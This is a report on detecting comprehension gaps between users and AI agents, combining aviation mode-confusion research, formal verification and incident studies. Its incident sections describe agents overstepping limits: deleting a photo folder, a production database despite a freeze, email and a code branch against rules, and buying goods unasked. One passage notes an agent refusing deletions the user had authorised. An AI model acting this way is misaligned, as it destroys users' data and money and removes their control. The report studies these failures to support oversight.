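# Detecting when a user no longer understands what an AI agent is doing for them

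## What it means to lose track of an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software, files or accounts. A person who delegates a task to an agent sets the goal and lets the agent choose the steps. That person sees only part of the work and can form false beliefs about what the agent has done, is doing or will do next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined the same problem among airline pilots since the 1980s. Detecting it in users of AI agents means comparing their beliefs about the task with the facts, early enough for them to change course.

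In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that reads, creates and edits files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. The agent then deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photographs, using the terminal, where deleted files bypass the Trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* adds that the usual recovery tools failed. Apple support then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photographs back.

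Davidov learned of the loss from the agent. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent reports that, while it was reorganising the photos, its script ran a delete command on what it took to be an empty folder. The permission about Office files therefore did not describe the step that caused the loss, and the agent was also wrong about the folder's contents. The evidence is thin. It consists of Davidov's posts and his screenshot, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the event as an allegation supported by one news report. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar later case from November 2026, in which William Baude of the University of Chicago lost a year of lecture notes to Claude and later recovered them through Dropbox.

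### Task state and comprehension gap

The task state is whatever is true of a task at a given moment: what the agent has done, what is under way, what it has permission to do and what the user can still undo. A comprehension gap is a difference between the task state and the user's belief about it that could change what the user would decide. Davidov did not know that a delete command was about to run on the photo folder, and this was a comprehension gap because he would have stopped the agent if he had known. He presumably did not know the order in which the agent renamed files either, but knowing it would not have changed his decisions.

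Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe delegation as an episode that begins when the user hands over authority and ends when the outcome returns. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents and selected 695 cases in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. They derived 12 kinds of failure from these cases and coded each case as low autonomy (the user takes part in every contribution the system makes) or high autonomy (the system takes the lead between points of user involvement).

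Wang and colleagues file the Cowork case under "limited visibility", which covers users who cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do. Only 38 of the 695 incidents fall there, 19 at each level of autonomy. But comprehension gaps extend well beyond that category. "Boundary violation", with 261 incidents, covers agents that go past what users understood they had delegated, and "failure goes undetected", with 152, covers errors that nobody notices before they affect later actions or other people. One incident can count under several categories. They also warn that their counts reflect what journalists and others reported and do not measure how often each failure happens. The record is probably least complete for comprehension gaps, because users who never discover a mistake cannot report it.

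Their central finding is that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of user involvement. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so it is one place to look for the cause when a user loses track. The same model on the same task can keep one user well informed and leave another unaware of what it is doing.

### Three levels of situation awareness

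Situation awareness is the human factors term for an accurate, current grasp of what is going on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. A delegated task can go wrong at each level.

Davidov's failure was one of perception. According to Wang and colleagues, he could not see which files the agent was removing, so he had nothing to interpret.

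At the level of comprehension, a person may see the facts but misjudge what they mean. In one incident in the taxonomy, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. The agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete production data. A user could have known exactly which token the agent had without knowing that it gave the agent this ability.

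Projection concerns what the agent will do next. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. He had good reason to think the agent was searching, and it was, but he did not foresee that it would then buy a dozen through the delivery service Instacart, charging about $31 to his card.

A trace, the record of an agent's steps that a user sees on screen or finds in a log, mainly helps the user perceive what the agent is doing. Even a perfect trace would have shown the PocketOS token with nothing to mark it as dangerous, and would have shown the egg purchase only once the agent had begun it.

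### Modes and surprises in the cockpit

The closest precedent is mode confusion in airliners whose computers can fly most of a route. A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input or event, and mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of a cockpit where pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display. There, 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft follows.

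Psychologists first described errors of this kind in simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key, so a confused user could cause harm only by acting. Sarter and Woods argued that this description no longer fit cockpit automation, which also changes modes without a direct command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when the system prevents an unsafe manoeuvre. This means a pilot can also make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore wrote about mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

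Losing track of what automation is doing can lead to a crash, as it did at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without knowing that the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude. At that point, the selection also switched the system into OPEN DESCENT, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores altitude limits the crew has programmed. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact.

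An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the sequence that leads to one. First, a mistaken input, a mode change the crew did not command, or a similar event creates a gap between what the crew believes and what the system is set up to do. The crew does not notice the gap until the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should level off. Crews generally did not catch the problem from the displays. A detector that relies on the user's surprise will therefore be late, and it is more useful to look for the gap before the surprise occurs.

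Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest when three conditions coincide:

- the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction;
- its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works;
- it gives weak feedback about its current and future behaviour.

### What pilots knew about the flight management system

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that steers an aircraft along a route the pilots enter. They designed a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, based on problems that pilots had reported to them or that they had seen while watching pilots in training. Twenty airline pilots flew it on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training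 on the aircraft. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control. During quiet stretches, the pilots answered questions about the system while the simulation kept running.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The unusual situations went much worse.

| Situation | What the pilot had to know | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 disconnected it at once; 16 left the step out |
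| Predicting the mode indications during take-off | Two indications show what the automatic throttle is doing | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Knowing when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet, with the automatic throttle armed | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode | Three methods work | 3 named all three; 7 knew none |

In another test, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the final descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had vanished. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays, but concluded that a missing indication is a poor way to announce a fault.

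Sarter and Woods also found that some pilots could explain after the flight how the automatic throttle behaves but had failed to use that knowledge during it. They call this inert knowledge. Pilots also appeared to overrate their grasp of the system. One remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The evidence for overconfidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from comparing these results with earlier surveys, but it still gives a reason to doubt a user who reports that everything is clear.

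The percentages show which misunderstandings can go unnoticed in trained people, but not how often they appear on ordinary flights. The pilots were volunteers, several of the tests asked them what they would do instead of having them do it, and Sarter and Woods filled the flight with situations they expected to cause trouble.

Experience helped with some tasks. All six of the newer pilots and half of the experienced ones had trouble using the system's highest level of automation to join a course away from a radio beacon. But a later survey suggests that flying hours alone do not fill the gaps in pilots' understanding. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain events in which the automation had surprised a crew, and analysed 178 questionnaires. For the simplest event, 83 per cent gave only acceptable explanations,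 compared with 21 per cent for the most complex. Neither flight hours, experience with automation nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who would do well.

### Why flexible automation asks more of the person watching

The flight management system offered at least five ways to change altitude. This choice is useful, as manufacturers say, but Sarter and Woods point out that it also requires the pilot to know how each method works, when to prefer it, how to switch between methods and which one is active. The indications are spread across several displays, and the pilot has to combine them. Because the system can run for a long time on one instruction, a wrong setting may have no visible effect until much later.

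Woods and Sarter also describe an escalation principle, in which a situation requires more monitoring and communication as it becomes more unusual or fast-moving. The extra work of using the automation therefore comes when the person has the least capacity for it. Pilots coped by learning a few methods well and ignoring the rest, which worked on ordinary days and hid the gaps in their knowledge.

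An AI agent is even more flexible. Its user can ask for almost anything in ordinary language, and the agent can choose among many ways to do it.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions hold for a person who delegates to an agent. The agent takes many steps on one instruction, the user has at best a rough idea of how it works, and the feedback is often weak. In the cockpit study, five of the six newer pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a human colleague, who would understand from the target alone what to do. Users are probably even more likely to expect that understanding from an agent that accepts instructions in plain English.

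The comparison with aviation is weaker for modes. A cockpit has many modes, but the list is finite and engineers wrote down the rules for each. Some agent products also have true modes, such as a setting that makes the agent ask before every step, and a user can be wrong about which is active. But much of what users treat as a mode is only an instruction. In July 2025 a company founder placed Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze on changes, and it deleted his production database anyway. He had reason to believe that a no-changes mode was on, but as Wang and colleagues observe, a prohibition typed into a prompt is one request among others and does not prevent the agent from acting. Without a complete list of modes and transitions, the formal methods that aviation researchers developed to compare user and machine models can cover only parts of an agent's behaviour.

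Pilots and users of agents also differ in training. The cockpit findings come from professionals who had studied their system and would face checks on it, while most users of agents have had no such preparation. These users surely understand less about the agent's inner workings, but they may know more about what matters in the task. Davidov's family, for example, knew the value of the photo folder, which the agent's script did not take into account. The pilots' error rates therefore don't show whether users of agents would make more errors or fewer.

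Users are also often away while an agent works. An aircraft's crew can feel or see it misbehave, but a user may get no sign that an agent has deleted a folder. In one incident, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and queued instructions to move funds, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone. While the user is away, a detector has no puzzled remarks or hesitation to pick up, so its first chance to find the gap in the user's understanding may come when the user returns.

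The last difference is that Mauro and colleagues chose events in which the automation was working properly and the pilots' understanding was wrong, whereas in the Cowork case the agent was mistaken too. If Davidov had asked it a moment earlier what it was about to delete, an honest reply would have been "an empty folder", and he would have believed something false. Judging a user's belief therefore requires checking it against the files, accounts and executed commands, not just the agent's summary of them.

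### Distress, distrust, disagreement and not looking

A comprehension gap concerns what a user believes, and it can exist without any visible emotion. Davidov was calm while he misunderstood what was happening and became alarmed when he learned the truth. Users can also be distressed when they do understand what an agent is doing. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw start to delete her email en masse. She sent it repeated commands to stop, and had to reach her computer to end the process after more than 200 messages had been deleted. She had good reason to be distressed, but a clearer explanation would not have helped her because she understood what was happening and lacked only control.

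Distrust is a judgement about an agent's reliability, and it may be based on excellent understanding. After the recovery, Davidov advised others not to let Cowork touch "anything that is hard to repair". His advice reflects a better understanding of the risk than he had before, even if it is too cautious. A user can also trust an agent despite a gap in understanding, as Davidov did when he gave permission.

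A user who disagrees with what an agent did still understands what it did. For example, a user might have wanted their photographs sorted by person and know that the agent sorted them by date. This user needs a different result. Treating the complaint as confusion and explaining the sorting again would waste their time and probably annoy them.

The hardest case to separate from losing track is a deliberate choice not to look. Delegation would be pointless if users had to follow every step. Even pilots do not watch their mode indications continuously, and Sarter and Woods ask only that they foresee changes well enough to look at the right moment. A user who knows that an agent may delete duplicate files, accepts the risk and stops watching has no comprehension gap, even if they can report little about the details. But the choice covers only what the user had in mind when making it. A decision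 not to supervise the removal of temporary files does not extend to the loss of a photo archive. Once the agent's work reaches the archive, whether or not anyone is watching, the user has a comprehension gap.

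## Deciding what the user needs to understand

To detect a comprehension gap, someone first has to decide what the user should know. Users shouldn't be expected to know the whole task state, because people delegate to avoid following every step, and a detector using that standard would flag every user.

### Facts that would change the next decision

The definition of a comprehension gap suggests a better standard, under which the user needs to understand a fact only if a false belief about it would change their next decision. To apply this test, a designer compares what the user would do next if they believed something false about the task with what they would do if they knew the truth. If the user would do the same thing in both cases, the designer can leave the fact out. Doing nothing counts as a decision, because an agent may carry on while the user waits.

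For example, a travel-booking agent might be able to search for trips, hold one or buy one. Its user asks for a weekend in Lisbon. Months earlier, for a work trip, the user gave the agent standing permission to buy anything below $400 without asking, and has since forgotten. The agent finds a $385 trip leaving on Friday and a $360 trip leaving on Saturday. It buys the Friday trip, which is non-refundable. The user sees both trips on the screen and believes the agent is waiting for them to choose.

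The user does not need to know how many websites the agent searched, because they would pick the same trip either way. They do need to know about the purchase, so that they don't order a second trip. They also need to remember the standing permission, because they might want to withdraw it before the next search. And they need to know about a misspelt passenger name, so that they can correct it now, before it causes trouble at the airport.

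The difficulty is that the designer has to guess what users would decide, and users differ.

### Material facts in medicine and in EU law

Informed consent law addresses the same difficulty, since no doctor can explain everything about an operation. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider significant when deciding about the treatment. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and extended it to any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, and the court concluded that she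 would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had known.

Both parts of the *Montgomery* test are useful for agents. A designer can write a default standard for a reasonable user in advance. For example, almost everybody would want to know that a purchase is non-refundable. The agent can then add whatever a particular user has said is important, such as being unable to leave before Saturday. The legal test is somewhat wider than the next-decision test, because a patient may care about a risk and still choose the same treatment. The next-decision test keeps the list short but leaves out some things that users would have liked to hear.

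Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand the systems' capacities and limitations, monitor their operation, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

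An ordinary travel-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify which facts about a running task they need to know, so the designer still has to list them.

### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Intuition is a poor way to find cases where an ordinary instruction has an unusual effect. Researchers who study mode confusion search for such cases more systematically. They model the machine as a set of states, with rules for how events move it between states, and they model the user's beliefs about the machine the same way. They then run both models on the same events and look for reachable pairs of states in which the user's belief doesn't match the machine's actual state.

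*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) applies this kind of description to an incident in Degani's car. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about 10 miles, and forgot that the cruise control was engaged. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the accelerator to let the car slow down. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an intersection that was luckily empty.

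The car's switches look the same whether the cruise control is on but not engaged, or engaged but overridden by the driver with the pedal. When the driver lifts their foot, the car keeps slowing in the first case and resumes its set speed in the second. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the switches which would happen. The standard therefore has to include the system's current state as well as its rules. Similarly, the travel user could remember every detail of the standing permission and still not know that the agent had just used it.

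*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses a computer to make the comparison. Its example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. A captain who had to climb to 5,000 feet armed the autopilot's "capture" function, which stops the climb at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because capture was disarmed, nothing would stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The aircraft climbed past that altitude and levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

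Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its vertical mode, which has four possible values, and whether capture is armed. He gave the pilot a simpler model with one variable, `ideal_capture`, which is true while the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. It becomes true when the pilot arms capture, and false when the aircraft arrives or the pilot presses the button again. The two descriptions agree if the following condition holds in every state:

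`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or vertical_mode = levelling_off)`

The requirement is that the pilot expects the aircraft to stop climbing if and only if the autopilot is set to stop it. A program called Murφ tried the possible events in different orders and found a violation in 0.24 seconds. In that violation, the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft nears the set altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb. The same sequence occurred in the simulator.

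Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed. The program found a new disagreement: if the pilot told the aircraft to hold its present altitude, the autopilot disarmed capture, but capture stayed armed in the pilot's model. He reversed that part of the repair, and a third disagreement appeared. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreements. Because fixing one disagreement can create another, a designer has to repeat the search after every change.

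In a further test, Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. He also added a light that showed whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before each action. The program still found many moments when the pilot's belief didn't match the machine's state, but none of them followed an action by the pilot. Rushby argues that the two need to match only at those points, when the pilot has to predict what an action will do, so a false belief does no harm if the pilot corrects it before acting.

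This supports judging a user's understanding by their next decision, but that test is not enough for agents. Rushby's pilot checks the light because she is about to do something. A user who thinks an agent is waiting has no reason to check, and the agent may spend their money in the meantime. The user's belief about the task therefore also needs to match its actual state before the agent takes a step it cannot undo.

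### When a difference counts as confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, turn the comparison into a formal definition. They first reduce the machine and the user's model to whatever is relevant to safety. They also allow for the user's senses, because people can compare their expectations only with what they perceive. Let P be the machine as the user perceives it and S the user's model of it. A trace is a sequence of events. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the system may refuse after s. There is no mode confusion if

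traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

The condition on traces requires that the machine never do anything that is impossible under the user's model. The condition on failures requires that it never refuse anything that is guaranteed under that model. Buying the Friday trip breaks the condition on traces once the user perceives the purchase. If the user was counting on a hold, an agent that cannot buy the trip because the hold has lapsed breaks the condition on failures.

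The user's model can be vaguer than the machine, because the relation runs in one direction only. If the travel user realizes they don't know whether the agent has already bought a trip, they are not confused, because their model allows both possibilities. They would presumably ask before ordering anything. A detector should therefore treat "I'm not sure" differently from a confident wrong answer.

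As in the cockpit, a mismatch between what the user believes and what the system has done can surprise the user well after it begins. The mismatch begins when the agent buys the Friday trip, but the user may not find out until the card statement arrives.

### The travel booking, state by state

The travel agent's behaviour follows three rules:

- After a search, the agent can wait, place a free hold on a trip or, if the trip costs less than $400, buy it.
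- A hold lapses after 24 hours.
- When the user names a trip to book, the agent buys it.

The user is right about the last rule but wrong about the other two. They believe the agent always waits after a search, and that a hold lasts until they decide. These two errors cause all the disagreements in the table below.

| What the agent has done | What the user believes | The user's next instruction | Result |
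|---|---|---|---|
| Started searching | It is searching | None | The search continues |
| Placed a free hold on the Friday trip | It is waiting, with nothing on hold | "Book the Saturday one" | The agent buys one trip and the hold lapses at no cost |
| Let its hold on the Friday trip lapse | The Friday trip is on hold | "I'll decide tomorrow" | The Friday trip may sell out |
| Bought the Friday trip | It is waiting for a choice | "Book the Saturday one" | The user owns two non-refundable trips |
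| Bought the Friday trip | It has bought the Friday trip | "Add it to my calendar" | The agent adds the right trip |

The double booking happens when the user asks for a weekend in Lisbon, the agent buys the Friday trip, and the user, unaware of the purchase, writes "Book the Saturday one". The user expects to end up with one trip, but the agent buys a second, and the user has spent $745 on two overlapping weekends.

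The agent had permission for the first purchase and a direct instruction for the second, and the user's message makes sense for someone who hasn't chosen yet. Neither the agent's actions nor the user's message looks wrong alone, so a monitor would probably miss the problem unless it compared the agent's log with the user's messages.

The table also helps to keep the standard short. A user who doesn't know about a free hold has a false belief, but would give the same instruction anyway and loses nothing, so the standard can leave the hold out. It should include the lapse of a hold, because the user may be relying on the hold. If the designer fixes the double booking by having the agent hold trips instead of buying them, more users will rely on holds, and more of them will lose a trip when a hold lapses. Rushby found the same pattern in the autopilot.

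Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish four possible causes of the same false belief. Here, the user may never have known that the permission covered private trips, may have known but dismissed it as irrelevant to this one, may have missed the purchase confirmation, or may have seen the confirmation and forgotten it. A reminder of the rule would help in the first case but would do little for someone who knows the rule and missed the confirmation.

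The method needs only a list of what the agent can do, which is manageable for actions such as paying, deleting and sending. This matters because a designer cannot write down every state of an agent that runs on a language model, or predict which option it will choose. The designer can also ignore most detail. For example, the analysis needs to include whether a trip costs less than $400, but not its exact price. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, simplify their model of a robotic wheelchair in the same way by treating every speed above 80 centimetres per second as "fast". The analysis does not cover misunderstandings about what the user meant, such as which weekend they had in mind, unless the designer adds them as states.

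### The smallest model that is still safe

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, give two requirements for the information available to the user, in order of priority. It must be correct for the task, and there should be as little of it as possible.

One example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, grouped into low, medium and high gears. The driver is responsible only for knowing the gear, but a display that shows only the gear is inadequate because the driver can't always predict what the lever will do. Pushing the lever up from low gear leads to medium from two of its three internal states and to high from the other. The display therefore has to split low gear in two, although the driver never needs to distinguish the two states that lead to medium. An AI travel agent that displays "trip found" both before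 and after it pays has the same fault.

*Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) calls the simplest adequate model a minimal safe mental model. It describes a study for Airbus that tried to find one for the A340's autopilot. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots considered the conditions behind 268 possible mode changes and rated how important it was for safety that the pilot know about each condition, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). The researchers kept the conditions that averaged above 2.5. To engage both autopilots together, for example, a pilot had to know about the two pushbuttons, which scored 3.8, but not about the limits on the aircraft's pitch, which scored 1.5.

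A team that builds an agent could copy this procedure in an afternoon by listing what the agent can do and under which conditions, then asking experienced users to rate how dangerous it would be not to know each item. But ratings alone are not enough. The Airbus experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. Crow and colleagues warn that experts work from remembered incidents and can miss rare combinations.

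One such combination occurred several times on the Airbus A320. The crew was descending steeply and had already entered the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, which was above the aircraft. When they extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed dropped below their current speed. The automatic speed protection then changed mode and made the aircraft climb. Murφ found this sequence using only a simple model of the autopilot. Crow and colleagues propose using such searches to check experts' models. A team could similarly rate its facts first, then search for harmful outcomes that become possible when the user does not know the low-rated ones.

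Rare events need particular care because users forget them. *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) draws on Javaux's proposal that people simplify what they learned in training as they gain experience, forgetting transitions that seldom happen and merging rules that resemble each other. A user could easily forget a permission that last mattered months ago, or merge "hold" and "buy" into "book".

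*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives another criterion for when an operator knows enough. The operator's knowledge must be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is doing something it should not. Adequacy is a reason to include permissions even when the agent is respecting them, because a user who does not know about the $400 limit cannot tell that a $450 purchase breaches it.

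Moses and Shamo also describe a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows only that the fluid is above the critical level, and if the light is unreliable, the driver does not know even that. Similarly, a user can conclude from an agent's silence that nothing has been bought only if the agent reliably reports every purchase.

### Why real users' models are hard to obtain

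All these methods need a description of what the user believes, which researchers have found hard to get. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that people keep learning and forgetting, so their mental models change. What people know in the long term also differs from the simplified version they use during a task. They say interviews and observation therefore give somewhat random results, while a model taken from training material doesn't describe any particular person. Nearly two decades later, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, still describe extracting an accurate model from a person as a challenge.

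This matters less when the goal is to improve a design. Rushby argues that most automation surprises in the literature came from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. A generic model based on the manual and the displays is then enough to expose the fault. The designer of the travel agent can assume that users expect to be asked before any purchase.

A generic model shows where users could go wrong, but not whether a particular user has. A user who remembers the permission and one who has forgotten it see the same screen. The formal analysis can identify which beliefs a detector should check, but evidence of what a user believes has to come from that user.

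### Limits that users think the software enforces

Permissions deserve the closest attention, because users are often wrong about what a limit does. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied public bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. Yan screened 106 of 1,161 candidate reports and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent, or the controls on it, did not behave as the person expected. Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the limits that a person expects to hold once they allow an agent to continue without further approval.

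| How the person's belief differed from the software | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules in a project folder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The person treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | An agent that was to show a list before deleting old notes deleted thousands of current ones |
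| The person did not know that the agent could do something | 5 | An agent put the user's sign-in email address into the records of code changes |
| The person understood the control correctly and it failed | 3 | An agent twice deleted a branch of code although the tool listed the rules against it as active |

In 23 of the 30 episodes, people had a concrete basis for their expectation, such as documentation or a setting they had configured, but were wrong about what the software would do with it. In the folder case, the agent edited files through ordinary shell commands, so the rules never loaded. The person noticed a corrupted file days later, after it had reached the backups. More reliable controls would have prevented only the three failures in the last row. In most of the other cases, people needed to know what the control covered.

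A user can overestimate an agent's permissions as well as its restrictions. One Codex user had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval. The agent still refused deletions that the user had explicitly authorised, because a hidden setting for the task overrode the visible one.

In another Codex episode, the software reported an error although the change had already gone through, so the user tried again and created duplicate work. As in the travel example, the instruction was reasonable, but the user had misread the state of the task.

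No report described somebody noticing the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during it, five after it but before further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. The way Yan chose the episodes partly explains this, since someone who spots a problem early and prevents it has little to report. The counts also cannot show how common each kind of error is, because Yan selected well-documented cases, coded all of them alone and did not run a planned check of coding consistency. The episodes are still good evidence that these errors happen to capable people, since most of those involved were experienced developers with access to logs and often to the source code. The user of an AI travel agent has much less information.

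The standard should therefore include each permission's scope and how it is enforced. For the $400 limit, it should specify whether the limit applies to each purchase or to the total, since a limit on each purchase allowed the agent to spend $745 in total. It should also specify whether the payment system refuses larger amounts or the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

### A template for the standard

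The facts that pass the next-decision test mostly fall under five headings. The table lists them for the moment after the agent has bought the Friday trip. In this example, the payment system checks each purchase against the limit, and the user has a work trip the following week.

| Heading | Entry for the travel task | A false belief and what it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Effects so far | The agent has bought the Friday trip for $385, and it is non-refundable | "It hasn't bought anything", so the user orders the Saturday trip |
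| Current goal | One weekend in Lisbon; the agent treats any trip the user names as a new purchase | "It will swap one trip for the other", so the user names a different trip |
| Permissions | The agent may buy any trip below $400 without asking; the payment system enforces this for each purchase, not for the total | "It always asks first", so the user leaves it running |
| Next irreversible step | The agent will buy the next trip that the user tells it to book | "It will place a hold first", so the user books a trip just to compare |
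| What must stay untouched | The work trip; only a written instruction protects it | "It can't change that booking", so the user tells it to fix any clashes |

The first column stays the same from task to task. The entries have to come from receipts, account records and settings, since the agent's own summary may be wrong. An entry becomes outdated whenever the agent acts or a permission changes. For example, before the Friday trip was bought, buying it was the next irreversible step, and the user most needed to know that.

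## Signs of confusion in what the user says and does

The template records the facts of the task. The easiest evidence to gather about what the user believes about those facts is what they type and do during the task, because the agent can read it without asking them anything. Users who understand the task also send most of these signals, so the designer needs to know what else could cause each one.

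### Repair as a signal

Repair is what people do in conversation to fix a misunderstanding, such as rephrasing or asking what the other person meant. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) distinguishes the trouble source that causes the difficulty, the initiation that signals something is wrong, and the completion that fixes it. If the travel agent writes "The Friday trip is sorted" and the user replies "Sorted how?", the word "sorted" is the trouble source and the user's question initiates the repair. The agent completes it by explaining that it has bought the trip for $385.

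*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which speakers initiated repair about once every 1.4 minutes. But a repair shows only that the user had trouble with something in the conversation, not that they have a false belief about the task. Lachenmaier and colleagues also point out that people sometimes treat a correct remark as a problem.

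An agent can also make things worse by responding badly to a repair. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five language models from 2024 and 2025 about 5,100 maths problems, half of them unsolvable, and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept its correct answers to solvable problems at least 99 per cent of the time, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 kept its correct answers only 57 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems. If the travel user asks "Are you sure?", the agent should therefore check the receipt before it replies. Otherwise it might withdraw a true statement and create the misunderstanding that the user was trying to clear up.

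### Questions about what the agent is doing

The most direct sign that a user has lost track is the question "What is it doing?" The travel user might ask it because the screen has jumped from search results to a payment page, but they might also ask because the agent is slow, because they are curious about how it works, or because they have a sensible habit of checking. A user who asks at least knows that they are unsure, and an accurate answer will usually clear up the confusion.

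The wording of a question often reveals more than the fact that the user asked one. A user who asks "Have you bought anything yet?" may have no fixed belief either way. If the agent has already bought the Friday trip, "Which of the two is cheaper?" suggests that the user thinks the choice is still open. The agent could truthfully answer "Saturday, by $25" without correcting that false belief. But the user may also know about the purchase and want to check whether the agent chose well.

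### Repeated prompts in 84,000 finance and health chats

Users who rephrase a request may have had trouble with the previous reply. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) looks for such trouble in more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about finance and health. It counts repeated prompting and requests for clarification after a misunderstanding. The conversations date from July to October 2025 and come from US users who agreed to share them for payment.

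To find repeated prompts, Wang, Bilal and Zaman wrote a rule that compares each prompt with every earlier prompt in the same conversation. It strips out common words and computes a similarity score. If A and B are the sets of words that remain in the two prompts, the score is the largest of these numbers:

- the similarity of the two prompts as strings of characters, from 0 to 1;
- |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of all the words that appear in both prompts;
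- 0.85 × |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), which is high when the longer prompt contains most of the shorter one.

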